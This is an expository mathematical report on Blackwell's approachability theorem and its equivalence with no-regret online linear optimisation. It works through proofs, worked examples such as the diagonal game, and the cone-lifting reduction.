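# Blackwell approachability and online linear optimisation: the theorem, the equivalence, and what they assume about cooperation

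## Vector payoffs, target sets and regret

Blackwell approachability is a theory of repeated games in which the player's payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The player tries to steer the average payoff into a region fixed beforehand, whatever the opponent does. The central theorem, from the statistician David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), gives the exact condition under which the player can succeed. Online linear optimisation is a theory of repeated decisions in which a decision-maker commits to a choice in each round, then learns the resulting loss. The aim is a total loss not much higher than that of the best single choice in hindsight.

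Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010, usually dated 2011 in later papers) proved in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* that an algorithm for either problem can be used to build an algorithm for the other. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, extended the equivalence to gradient equilibrium, a goal from online statistics in which the average gradient of the losses must go to zero. All of these guarantees hold against a hostile opponent. How the same algorithms behave towards someone who would be glad to cooperate is a separate and harder question.

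### Games with one number at stake

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other side loses. In matching pennies, for example, each side shows heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed. The player can avoid this by using a mixed action, a probability distribution over the available moves. Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book with showing that in most games sticking to one move puts a player at a disadvantage.

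If the player shows heads with probability x and the opponent with probability y, the player's expected payoff is u(x,y) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

If the player knows y before choosing, showing heads when y is above 1/2 and tails otherwise earns |2y − 1|, which is never below 0. If the player has to commit first and the opponent replies, choosing x = 1/2 earns 0 for every y, while any other x lets the opponent push the payoff below 0. The best payoff the player can guarantee is therefore 0 in both cases, so knowing the opponent's mix in advance does not raise it.

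Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every finite zero-sum game:

max over x of (min over y of u(x,y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x,y)).

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel had suspected that some games would have no value even with mixed strategies.

*Mathematics of Machine Learning*, the lecture notes of Rigollet and Forrow (2015), gives the most useful reading of the theorem for this report. If the player has, for every mix of the opponent's, some reply that earns at least c, then the player also has a single mix, a "silver bullet", that earns at least c against all of them.

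### Payoffs that are vectors

Now suppose each round's payoff is a vector. If one plan yields (3,0) and another yields (0,3), neither payoff is larger, so the question "how much can the player guarantee?" has no answer. A weighted sum of the coordinates would make the game scalar again, but it would fix the rate of exchange between them in advance.

Blackwell instead asked whether the player can guarantee that the payoff vector lies in a given set S. The earlier question, whether the player can guarantee at least c, is the special case where S is the set of numbers from c upwards.

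Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, formally defines a vector-payoff game by a convex set of actions X for the player, a convex set Y for the opponent, a payoff function u, and a target set S that is closed and convex, meaning that S contains its own boundary and the whole segment between any two of its points. The function u is biaffine, which means that, with y fixed, blending two actions x in some proportion blends their payoffs in the same proportion, and likewise for y with x fixed. Finite games fit this definition. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, an early follow-up to Blackwell, starts from a payoff table in which each cell holds a point in space, and mixing over rows and columns averages the points.

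Two conditions are natural for such a game. The stronger is that a single action x puts u(x,y) in S for every y. The weaker, called the response condition, is that for every opponent action y there is some player action x, which may depend on y, with u(x,y) in S. With scalar payoffs and a target of the form "at least c", the minimax theorem makes these conditions equivalent. With vector payoffs, the response condition can hold even when no single action works, as Abernethy and colleagues show with a very small example, here called the diagonal game.

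The player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is (x,y), and S is the diagonal of points (z,z) with z between 0 and 1. The response condition holds because a player who knows y can choose x = y. But no fixed x keeps the payoff in S for every y. For example, x = 0.5 gives the payoff (0.5, y), which is in S only when y = 0.5.

So the minimax theorem, transplanted word for word, is false for vectors. Blackwell's way out was to let the players repeat the game and to ask only about the average. In each round t the player picks xₜ, knowing everything the opponent did in earlier rounds. The opponent then picks yₜ and may take xₜ into account. After T rounds the average payoff is

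(1/T) × (u(x₁,y₁) + u(x₂,y₂) + … + u(x_T,y_T)),

and S is approachable if the player has a strategy that makes the distance between this average and S shrink to zero, whatever sequence the opponent plays. The definition leaves the player a good deal of slack. Individual rounds may land far from S, and the average need never enter S as long as it gets arbitrarily close.

The diagonal is approachable, and Rigollet and Forrow give a simple strategy: the player plays 0 in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. The sums of the two players' moves then differ only by the opponent's latest move, which is at most 1, so after T rounds the two coordinates of the average payoff differ by at most 1/T. If the opponent alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 for a hundred rounds, the player plays 0, 1, 0, 1. Every payoff is then (0,1) or (1,0), as far from the diagonal as this game allows, but the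 average is exactly (0.5, 0.5).

Copying works here because of this game's particular structure. A general strategy needs a condition that the player can use one round at a time, and Blackwell used halfspaces to state one. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, or formally the set of points z with ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ c. Here θ is a direction, c is a threshold, and the inner product ⟨θ,z⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The halfspace condition requires that for every halfspace containing S, the player has one action that keeps the payoff in that halfspace whatever the opponent does.

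This is much weaker than requiring a silver bullet, because the action may change from one halfspace to the next. In the diagonal game, consider the halfspace of points whose first coordinate is at most the second. It contains the diagonal, and x = 0 keeps the payoff inside it for every y. The opposite halfspace, where the second coordinate is at most the first, requires x = 1. No single x works for both, since it would have to keep the payoff on the diagonal for every y.

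To check all the other halfspaces, let θ = (a, b). A halfspace that contains the diagonal contains its endpoints (0,0) and (1,1), so c ≥ 0 and c ≥ a + b. If b ≤ 0, choosing x = 0 gives b·y ≤ 0 ≤ c. If b > 0, choosing x = 1 gives a + b·y ≤ a + b ≤ c.

For a single halfspace, the vector game reduces to a scalar one because ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ is a number, so the minimax theorem applies again. This is why a closed convex set S meets the response condition exactly when it meets the halfspace condition, as Abernethy and colleagues prove. By Blackwell's theorem, each condition is necessary and sufficient for S to be approachable.

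### Online linear optimisation and regret

In the second problem, which has no target set, the player chooses a point xₜ from a bounded convex set K in each round, then learns a cost vector fₜ and incurs the cost ⟨fₜ,xₜ⟩. In the standard example, K is the set of mixed actions, each coordinate of fₜ is the cost of one pure action, and ⟨fₜ,xₜ⟩ is the average of these costs weighted by xₜ. There is no assumption about where the costs come from, so an adversary may pick fₜ after seeing xₜ.

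No strategy can promise a low total under those terms, since the adversary may simply make everything expensive. The usual yardstick is therefore relative. External regret, or regret for short, is the player's total cost minus the total cost of the best single fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret = (⟨f₁,x₁⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,x_T⟩) − min over x in K of (⟨f₁,x⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,x⟩).

A player has two actions, A and B, and faces three rounds with losses (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), where the first entry is the loss from A. Splitting evenly between the actions loses 0.5 each round, 1.5 in all. Always playing A would have lost 2 and always playing B would have lost 1. The regret against B, the better action, is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

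Regret compares the player with someone who held one action throughout. Switching from B to A and back to B would have brought the total cost to zero, but regret does not use that sequence as the benchmark. Regret also evaluates B on the same three cost vectors that the player met, even if those costs came from another person who would have acted differently towards a player who chose B every time. This is harmless when the costs come from the weather, but it is a real assumption when they come from an opponent who reacts.

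A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round goes to zero. Splitting evenly does well in the example above, but it is not a no-regret algorithm. If A costs 1 and B costs 0 in every round, splitting evenly has a total cost of T/2 after T rounds, while always playing B costs nothing. Playing whichever action has the lower total cost so far also fails. On the three costs above, with ties going to A, this rule picks A, then B, then A, and incurs a cost of 1 each time. Over a hundred rounds of the same alternation its total cost is 100, while playing either action throughout would cost 50.

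Any rule that puts all its weight on one action per round has the same weakness, because an adversary can always assign the loss to that action. The player's total loss is then T, while the two actions' totals add up to T, so the better action loses at most T/2 and the regret is at least T/2. To avoid this, the player has to mix, as in matching pennies. For every bounded K there is an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than a constant times the square root of T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on regret per round is a tenth as large.

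The minimax theorem can be derived from the existence of no-regret strategies, which the Hebrew University lecture notes *Playing games with Hannan, Von-Neumann, and Blackwell* set as an exercise. Suppose a zero-sum game is repeated for T rounds, the player uses a no-regret algorithm, and the opponent answers each xₜ with the y that is worst for the player. The player's payoff in each round, and therefore on average, is at most what a player who moves first can guarantee. Because the player has little regret, the average payoff is also nearly as high as that of the best fixed reply to the opponent's average mix, which is at least what a player who moves second can guarantee. The value of moving first is therefore at least the value of moving second minus the regret per round, which vanishes as T grows. Moving first can never be better than moving second, so the two values are equal.

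### How the two problems arose

Blackwell submitted his paper on vector payoffs in September 1954, and it appeared in March 1956. James Hannan came to regret from statistics. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls a teacher at Michigan who used to rattle the coins in his pocket and challenge the class to estimate them, day after day. This set Hannan thinking about how to pool information across a series of similar problems. In the mid-1950s he proved that a player in a repeated game can do about as well, on average, as the best fixed action would have done against the opponent's actual moves. The player uses a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves, which avoids the problems of always playing the action with the best record so far. Abernethy and colleagues date this result to 1956, but the paper came out in 1957, in a Princeton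 series that Blackwell had recommended.

Blackwell, not Hannan, noticed that approachability applied, and he included the observation in "Controlled random walks", a three-page paper. According to the bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica, the paper came from the Amsterdam mathematics congress of September 1954 and was in print by 1956.

Regret can be treated as a vector payoff with one coordinate per action, equal to the player's cost in that round minus the cost of that action. In the three-round example the vectors are (−0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They add up to (−0.5, 0.5), whose largest entry is the regret of 0.5. Let S be the set of vectors with no positive entry. The response condition holds because a player who knew the costs could choose the action with the lowest cost, which gives a vector in S. So S is approachable, and a player who approaches it has regret per round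 that goes to zero, which is Hannan's guarantee.

Blackwell observed only that approachability implies regret minimisation. Many researchers believed that approachability was strictly stronger until Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse.

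## Blackwell's theorem and the strategy that proves it

Blackwell's theorem applies to a vector-payoff game in which the action sets X and Y are convex and compact (bounded, with their boundaries included) and the payoff function u is biaffine. A closed convex target set S is approachable if and only if it meets either of two equivalent conditions. The response condition requires that for each y in Y, some x in X puts the payoff u(x, y) in S. The halfspace condition requires that for each halfspace containing S, some x in X keeps the payoff in that halfspace for every y in Y.

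Blackwell's main result was about halfspaces, and Abernethy and colleagues point out that the response form is essentially one of its corollaries. The response condition is usually easier to check because it lets you treat y as known. The halfspace condition is the one a player can act on during a game, before the opponent has moved.

### Why the two conditions agree

Suppose S meets the response condition, and take any halfspace that contains S, say the points z with ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ c. Consider the scalar game in which the player tries to make the number ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ small and the opponent tries to make it large. If the opponent has to move first, the player can answer y with an x that puts u(x,y) in S. The payoff is then in the halfspace too, so the number is at most c:

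max over y of (min over x of ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩) ≤ c.

In the halfspace condition the player moves first, so the order of moves has to be reversed. Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 permits this. It extends von Neumann's theorem to all compact convex action sets and to any continuous function that is convex in x and concave in y. A biaffine function is both, so

min over x of (max over y of ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩) ≤ c.

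Because X is compact, some action x* attains this minimum, and x* keeps the payoff in the halfspace whatever the opponent does.

Now suppose S fails the response condition, so there is an opponent action y₀ such that u(x,y₀) is outside S for every x. Let U be the set of payoffs u(x,y₀) as x varies. U is convex and compact because X is, and it is disjoint from S. Two disjoint closed convex sets, one of them compact, are a positive distance apart, so a hyperplane lies strictly between them. The halfspace on S's side of this hyperplane contains S and no point of U. No action puts the payoff in that halfspace against y₀, so the halfspace condition fails as well.

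Only the first half of this argument needs a minimax theorem. *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (Telgarsky, 2011) studies games in which no such theorem holds, such as matching pennies without mixed actions. If the player's target is to win 1, the player has a winning reply to each coin the opponent can show, but neither heads nor tails wins against both, so the target meets the response condition and fails the halfspace condition. Telgarsky proves that a version of the halfspace condition still determines which sets are approachable in such games, so the halfspace condition is the more basic of the two.

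Telgarsky also explains why the argument cannot be applied directly to S to find one action that works for the whole set. A payoff is outside S if it lies beyond S in at least one direction θ. In the one-shot game, the opponent in effect also picks θ, choosing the worst direction for the player given x and y. Because this θ changes with y, the game loses the concavity in y that Sion's theorem requires. With a single halfspace, θ is fixed, so the problem does not arise.

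### Why a set that fails the conditions is out of reach

Necessity follows from the same y₀. The opponent plays y₀ in every round. Since u is biaffine, the average payoff after T rounds is u(x̄,y₀), where x̄ is the average of the player's actions. This point lies in U, so the average payoff is always at least δ from S, where δ is the distance between U and S.

A set is excludable if the opponent has a strategy that, whatever the player does, keeps the average payoff at least some fixed distance from the set from some round on. The argument therefore proves not only necessity but also that every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable. In this sense, Blackwell's result is an analogue of the minimax theorem. In a scalar zero-sum game, for any threshold c, either the player can guarantee at least c or the opponent can hold the player below c.

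For example, suppose we shrink the target in the diagonal game, where the payoff is (x,y), to the points (z,z) with z at most 0.5. The response condition then fails for every y above 0.5. If the opponent always plays 1, the average payoff is (x̄,1), and its distance from the target is at least 0.5, with equality when x̄ = 0.5.

The notes *Approachability in Two-Player Games* prove necessity in a different way, through halfspaces. If the player can approach S, they can also approach every halfspace containing S, because an average close to S is at least as close to the halfspace. When the target is a halfspace, only the number ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ matters, and repetition does not help in a scalar game because the opponent has a fixed action that holds the number at or above its minimax value in every round. The player can therefore approach a halfspace only if a single action keeps the payoff inside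 it whatever the opponent does. Repetition helps only because the player has many halfspaces to deal with and can attend to them one at a time.

### The projection strategy

It remains to show that a player can approach any closed convex set S that meets the halfspace condition. Blackwell proves this by giving a strategy. Write aₜ for the average payoff after t rounds. The player chooses the first action arbitrarily and each later action as follows.

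1. If aₜ is in S, play anything.
2. Otherwise find pₜ, the point of S closest to aₜ, and let θ = aₜ − pₜ. This is the arrow from S to the current average.
3. Take the halfspace of points z with ⟨θ, z − pₜ⟩ ≤ 0, whose boundary passes through pₜ at right angles to θ. Play the action that keeps the payoff in this halfspace for every y.

The halfspace condition guarantees that the action in step 3 exists, and a halfspace oracle is a routine that finds it. Projection is only one of several ways to choose θ.

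Step 3 requires the halfspace to contain S. Suppose some point s of S lay outside it, so that ⟨θ, s − pₜ⟩ > 0. Because S is convex, it contains the segment from pₜ to s. Moving a fraction λ of the way along this segment changes the squared distance to aₜ by −2λ⟨θ, s − pₜ⟩ + λ²‖s − pₜ‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This change is negative for small λ, so S would contain a point closer to aₜ than pₜ is, which contradicts the choice of pₜ.

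The next payoff can be far from S, as long as it lands on the boundary or on S's side of it. The rest of the proof shows that this condition is enough by tracking the distance dₜ between aₜ and S.

Write uₜ₊₁ for the payoff in round t + 1. The new average is a blend of the old average and the new payoff, so

aₜ₊₁ − pₜ = [t(aₜ − pₜ) + (uₜ₊₁ − pₜ)] / (t + 1).

Multiplying by t + 1 and squaring the lengths gives

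(t + 1)²‖aₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖² = t²dₜ² + ‖uₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖² + 2t⟨aₜ − pₜ, uₜ₊₁ − pₜ⟩.

The last term is zero or negative, because aₜ − pₜ is θ and the player chose the action to make ⟨θ, uₜ₊₁ − pₜ⟩ ≤ 0. On the left, pₜ is a point of S, though perhaps no longer the closest one, so dₜ₊₁ is at most ‖aₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖. Finally, let D be the largest distance between any two possible payoffs. The player can ignore any part of S that no average payoff could ever reach, and then ‖uₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ is at most D. What remains is

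(t + 1)²dₜ₊₁² ≤ t²dₜ² + D².

Each round adds at most D² to the quantity t²dₜ². After T rounds it is at most T·D², and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives

d_T ≤ D/√T.

If all payoffs have length at most R, then D is at most 2R, which gives the bound 2R/√T in Rigollet and Forrow's lecture notes. With D = 1, the average payoff is within 0.1 of S after 100 rounds and within 0.01 after 10,000.

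The player's choice controls the term that matters. The product t·dₜ is the total error before averaging. If the new payoff could point in the same direction as θ, the total error could grow by D in every round, and the average would never get any closer. The player rules this out, so the worst new payoff is at right angles to the accumulated error, and by Pythagoras the squares add instead of the lengths. The total error then grows like √T, so the average error shrinks like 1/√T.

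### Chance, unequal weights and unreachable targets

So far u(x,y) has been the expected payoff of two mixed actions, but in an actual game each side draws a move at random, and the payoffs vary around their expected values. Perchet's *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) extends the proof to this case. Given the play so far, the last term in the recursion is still zero or negative on average, so the expected squared distance obeys the same kind of bound. If payoffs have length at most 1, the probability that the distance ever reaches η again after round T is at most 8/(η²T). With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is 8%. For convex sets, Perchet proves much sharper bounds, which fall exponentially in T.

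The 1/√T rate cannot be improved in general, as matching pennies shows. Let the target be the single number 0, which meets the response condition because mixing evenly gives an expected payoff of 0 against every y. If the opponent flips a fair coin each round, each actual payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the player does. The average of T such payoffs has an expected square of exactly 1/T. Perchet makes the same point with independent fair ±1 draws, and notes that the approachability bound matches it exactly.

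The recursion also covers averages in which some rounds count for more than others. If round t has weight wₜ, fixed independently of the players' moves, the bound in Perchet's survey becomes

D × √(w₁² + … + w_T²) / (w₁ + … + w_T).

With equal weights, the bound is again D/√T. If the player discounts the future, so that each round counts for a fraction β of the one before, the bound tends to D√((1 − β)/(1 + β)) as the game gets longer. For β = 0.99 this limit is about 0.07D. A more patient player gets a better guarantee, but for any fixed β below 1 this argument does not bring the bound to zero.

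If S is not approachable, the player can still follow the same rule, choosing the action that minimises the worst case of ⟨θ, u(x,y) − pₜ⟩, even if that worst case is positive. Let δ be the distance from S that the opponent can force in a single round when the player sees y first. Perchet shows that the average payoff still comes within δ of S, up to an error of order 1/√T. This works because the set of points within δ of S is convex and meets the response condition, and from any point outside this larger set, the direction back to it is the same as the direction back to S. The player is therefore following Blackwell's strategy for the larger set, without having to know δ. On the shortened diagonal, where δ = 0.5, the player ends up no more than about 0.5 away, and an opponent who always plays 1 can stop the player from getting closer.

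### The strategy in the diagonal game

In the full diagonal game, suppose the opponent plays 0.6 in every round and the player opens with 1. The first payoff is (1, 0.6). The closest point of the diagonal is (0.8, 0.8), so θ = (0.2, −0.2), and the halfspace to stay in is the set of points whose first coordinate is at most the second. The player next plays the safe action, x = 0. The average becomes (0.5, 0.6), which is on the other side of the diagonal. Now θ = (−0.05, 0.05), and the safe action is x = 1.

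In general, the player plays 0 when their average is above the opponent's and 1 when it is below. The distance to S is the gap between the two averages, divided by √2.

| Round | Player's move | Player's running average | Distance from average payoff to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The distance rises between rounds 3 and 4. The theorem allows this because it only sets an upper bound on the distance after each round. Here D is √2, the distance between opposite corners of the unit square, so the bound after five rounds is √2/√5, or about 0.63. The actual distances are far below it.

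After round 5 the average is exactly on the diagonal and any move is permissible. If the player chooses 1 again, the same five moves repeat, and the distance after T rounds is never more than 0.283/T. Against any opponent in this game, the player always moves against the sign of the accumulated gap, and one round changes that gap by at most 1, so it never exceeds 1. The distance is therefore at most 0.71/T, and Blackwell's strategy does about as well as copying the opponent's last move. The distance shrinks faster than 1/√T because the payoff's movement at right angles to θ runs along the diagonal and doesn't change the distance, whereas the general bound counts that movement in full.

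The player never plays 0.6, although doing so would have put each round's payoff in S. This is because Blackwell's strategy doesn't use a forecast of the opponent's play. A player who guessed that the opponent would stay at 0.6 could do better in this run, but could do worse if the guess were wrong.

### Targets that are not convex

The sufficiency proof uses convexity only once, to ensure that the halfspace touching S at pₜ contains all of S. If S is not convex, part of it may lie outside that halfspace, and in that case the halfspace condition no longer guarantees a safe action for that halfspace.

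The recursion only needs the safe action to exist, which gave Blackwell a sufficient condition for any closed set S. For every point outside S, there must be a closest point p in S and an action that keeps the payoff, for every y, on the side of the boundary through p away from the outside point. Later authors call a set with this property a B-set. The condition is also nearly necessary, since Xavier Spinat proved that a closed set is approachable exactly when it contains a B-set. Perchet's survey sketches the proof. *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games* (As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin, 2009) recasts the B-set condition as one about staying inside a set instead of getting to it. In the paper's continuous-time version of the game, S is a B-set exactly when a player who starts in S, and who knows the opponent's moves up to the present, can keep the average there forever.

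Every convex set is either approachable or excludable. Blackwell showed that this also holds for non-convex sets when payoffs are single numbers, but that some sets in the plane are neither, as Sorin (1992) recounts in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*.

The following game has such a set. The player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x, xy). The target S consists of two vertical segments, one with first coordinate 1/2 and second coordinate between 0 and 1/4, and the other with first coordinate 1 and second coordinate between 1/4 and 1. S meets the response condition because the player can choose x = 1 if y is at least 1/4 and x = 1/2 if y is smaller.

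The player cannot approach S. After many rounds a single payoff hardly moves the average, so the average cannot jump the gap between the segments. To stay close to S, it must therefore stay close to one of them. If it is near the segment at 1, the opponent plays 0 from then on, and the second coordinate sinks towards 0, below the segment's lower end at 1/4. If it is near the segment at 1/2, the opponent plays 1 from then on, and the second coordinate rises towards the first, which is 1/2, so the average leaves this segment too.

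But the opponent cannot exclude S either. At any point the player can start a stretch of play much longer than everything before it. For the first half, the player chooses x = 1 and tracks the opponent's average y. If that average is at least 1/2, the player continues with x = 1, and the payoff over the whole stretch averages 1 in the first coordinate and at least 1/4 in the second. If it is below 1/2, the player switches to x = 0, and the payoff over the stretch averages 1/2 in the first coordinate and less than 1/4 in the second. In both cases the average over the stretch is in S, and the earlier rounds barely affect the overall average. The player can repeat this indefinitely, so the opponent cannot keep the overall average away from S permanently.

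The player in this game can bring the average to S at any date chosen in advance but cannot keep it there. Blackwell's weak approachability requires only that, for each sufficiently long game of known length, the player has a strategy, possibly a different one for each length, that brings the final average close to S. Blackwell left open whether every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, and Vieille proved that it is in *Weak Approachability* (1992), using results on differential games of fixed duration. For the stronger notion, Telgarsky showed that when the minimax theorem holds for every direction θ, the opponent can avoid any set that the player cannot approach. Avoiding a set here means pushing the average a fixed distance away from it again and again, though perhaps not permanently.

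### What the theorem assumes

- The player knows the payoff function u and the target S, and both stay the same from round to round. Payoffs are bounded.
- The player sees enough of past play. The running average payoff is sufficient, as As Soulaimani and colleagues note, and so is a record of the opponent's past moves, as Katz showed. Katz also proved that a player who learns nothing about the opponent's moves can approach only those sets that some fixed mixed action already guarantees, which rules out the diagonal. Between these extremes the theory changes character. Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, describes a game with incomplete signals and a convex set that is neither approachable nor excludable.
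- The player cares only about the long-run average. Remembering everything is not essential. Perchet's survey reports a result of Ehud Lehrer and Eilon Solan that a player who recalls only the last M rounds can still bring the average within a distance of order 1/√M, by running Blackwell's strategy in blocks and starting afresh each time.
- The player moves without seeing the opponent's current y. With sight of it, the response condition would put every payoff in S and there would be nothing to prove. The opponent may know the player's mixed action xₜ, since the safe action works against every y, but may not see the move that the player then draws from it. An exercise in Que-sais je?'s *Blackwell Approachability*, a blog post, asks readers to show that the theorem can fail otherwise. Matching pennies is one answer: an opponent who sees the coin wins every round, although the target "at least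 0" meets the response condition.
- There is no assumption about the opponent's motives, rationality or payoffs. The opponent may be one hostile person, several people acting independently, or the weather, and the bound D/√T is the same for all of them.

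## Turning one problem into the other, in both directions

In each round of Blackwell's strategy, the player projects the average payoff onto S to find a direction θ, then plays an action that is safe for θ. Abernethy and colleagues noticed that any no-regret algorithm can supply θ in place of the projection. They also noticed that regret is a kind of distance to a suitably chosen target, so a strategy that approaches this target keeps regret small. Both conversions rely on a formula for the distance from a point to a cone.

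### Cones and their polars

A convex cone is a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points and the sum of any two of its points. Examples include a ray from the origin, a quadrant of the plane, and the set of vectors with no positive entry, which was the target for regret in the first section. Any convex set K generates a cone, cone(K), which consists of all non-negative multiples of points of K.

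The polar cone C° of a cone C is the set of directions θ with ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ 0 for all z in C. These directions make an angle of at least 90° with every nonzero vector in C. For example, if C is the set of vectors with no positive entry, C° is the set of vectors with no negative entry. If C is closed and convex, the polar of C° is C.

When the target C is a cone, the player only needs to consider halfspaces of the form ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ 0 with θ in the polar C°. If a halfspace ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ c contains C, then c ≥ 0, because C contains the origin. Also, θ is in C°, because if some z in C had ⟨θ,z⟩ > 0, a large enough multiple of z would also be in C and violate the bound. So the halfspace ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ 0 contains C too. It lies inside the original halfspace, so any action that is safe for it is also safe for the original.

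The distance from any point z to a closed convex cone C is

dist(z,C) = max over θ in C° with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨θ,z⟩.

To prove it, let p be the point of C closest to z, and let r = z − p. As in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, ⟨r, c − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every c in C. Taking c = 0 and then c = 2p, both of which are in C, gives ⟨r,p⟩ = 0. So ⟨r,c⟩ ≤ 0 for every c in C, which means that r is in C°. Now take any θ in C° of length at most 1. Since ⟨θ,p⟩ ≤ 0, we have ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ ⟨θ,r⟩ ≤ ‖r‖, so no such direction gives more than the distance. The direction r/‖r‖ gives exactly the distance, because ⟨r,z⟩ = ⟨r,p⟩ + ⟨r,r⟩ = ‖r‖². (If z is in C, θ = 0 gives the distance 0.)

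For example, let C be the vectors in the plane with no positive entry and let z = (3,4). The closest point of C is the origin, at distance 5, and the best direction is (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product with z is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

The formula expresses a distance as the best value that a single fixed θ can achieve. Regret contains a term of the same form, the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

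### Lifting a set into a cone

Most targets are not cones. The diagonal, for example, contains (1,1) but not (2,2). Abernethy and colleagues get around this by lifting every vector, adding a first coordinate equal to 1. A payoff u becomes (1,u), the target S becomes the set of points (1,s) with s in S, and C is the cone that these points generate. The slice of C at height 1 is a copy of S. The average of the lifted payoffs is the lifted average payoff, so it stays at height 1.

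A direction in the lifted space has the form (−c,θ). Its inner product with (1,z) is ⟨θ,z⟩ − c, so the direction belongs to C° exactly when ⟨θ,s⟩ ≤ c for every s in S. C° therefore represents all the halfspaces that contain S, with the threshold c stored in the extra coordinate.

Lifting shortens distances, because the cone contains points at other heights that may be closer to (1,z) than anything in the slice. Let ‖S‖ be the length of the longest vector in S, which has to be bounded for this purpose. Then

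dist((1,z),C) ≤ dist(z,S) ≤ (1 + ‖S‖) × dist((1,z),C).

The left-hand inequality holds because the lifted copy of S is part of C. For the other one, let α(1,s) be the point of C closest to (1,z), with s in S and α ≥ 0, and let h be the distance between them. The two points differ by 1 − α in the first coordinate and by z − αs in the others, so neither |1 − α| nor ‖z − αs‖ is more than h. Since z − s = (z − αs) − (1 − α)s,

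‖z − s‖ ≤ ‖z − αs‖ + |1 − α| × ‖s‖ ≤ (1 + ‖s‖) × h.

Abernethy and colleagues instead use similar triangles. Their argument implies that the ratio of the two distances always equals the length of a certain lifted vector. This is not true in general (in the diagonal game the ratio is 1), but the bound is correct.

A small distance in the lifted problem can correspond to a much larger one in the original. For example, if S is the interval from −10 to 10, the point 11 is at distance 1 from S, but (1, 11) is only about 0.1 from the lifted cone.

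Lee and colleagues set the extra coordinate to ‖S‖ instead of 1, and the factor is then at most 2, however large S is. In the interval example the lifted point becomes (10,11), which is about 0.7 from the cone. The larger coordinate makes the lifted payoffs longer, and regret bounds grow with the length of the cost vectors. Even so, if S and the payoffs both have size R, the final bound is of order R with a coordinate of R, compared with order R² for large R with a coordinate of 1. Both bounds depend on T in the same way.

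### From no-regret to approachability

Suppose S is closed, convex and bounded and satisfies the halfspace condition, and the player has a no-regret algorithm for online linear optimisation. The player runs it on the decision set K of all vectors in C° of length at most 1. Each round has four steps.

1. The no-regret algorithm picks a direction θₜ from K.
2. The halfspace oracle returns an action xₜ for which ⟨θₜ,(1,u(xₜ,y))⟩ ≤ 0 for every y.
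3. The opponent picks yₜ.
4. The player gives the algorithm the cost vector fₜ = −(1,u(xₜ,yₜ)).

Let ū be the average payoff after T rounds. By the distance formula,

dist((1,ū),C) = max over θ in K of ⟨θ,(1,ū)⟩ = −(1/T) × min over θ in K of (⟨f₁,θ⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,θ⟩).

Because of step 2, the algorithm's own cost ⟨fₜ,θₜ⟩ is never negative. Adding its total cost to the right-hand side can therefore only make that side larger:

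dist((1,ū),C) ≤ (1/T) × [(⟨f₁,θ₁⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,θ_T⟩) − min over θ in K of (⟨f₁,θ⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,θ⟩)].

The bracket is the regret. Undoing the lift gives

dist(ū,S) ≤ (1 + ‖S‖) × Regret/T,

which goes to zero.

Because of the minus sign in step 4, a direction has a low loss when payoffs lie far out along it. Low regret then means that the algorithm's total loss is close to that of the direction in which the average payoff sticks out of the cone the most. But the oracle keeps the algorithm's total loss at zero or above, so the average payoff cannot stick out very far in any direction.

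The costs in this construction depend on the algorithm's choices, since θₜ determines xₜ and the opponent may respond to xₜ. The regret guarantee still applies, because it holds even when an adversary sees each choice before setting the cost.

The requirement that S be bounded does no harm either. Suppose that no payoff is longer than L. By the response condition S contains at least one possible payoff, so the average payoff is within 2L of S, and the closest point of S has length at most 3L. The player can discard the rest of S, as Lee and colleagues do, and set the extra coordinate to 3L. (The bound they state for this general case leaves out the factor 2 from lifting, apparently by oversight.)

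*Predictive Blackwell approachability* (Farina, 2021) treats targets that are already cones and lets the algorithm choose any point in C°. The proof needs low regret only against directions of length at most 1. Standard gradient methods have regret of at most √(2(‖u₁‖² + … + ‖u_T‖²)) against those directions, where uₜ is the payoff in round t, so the distance is at most √2·R/√T if no payoff is longer than R.

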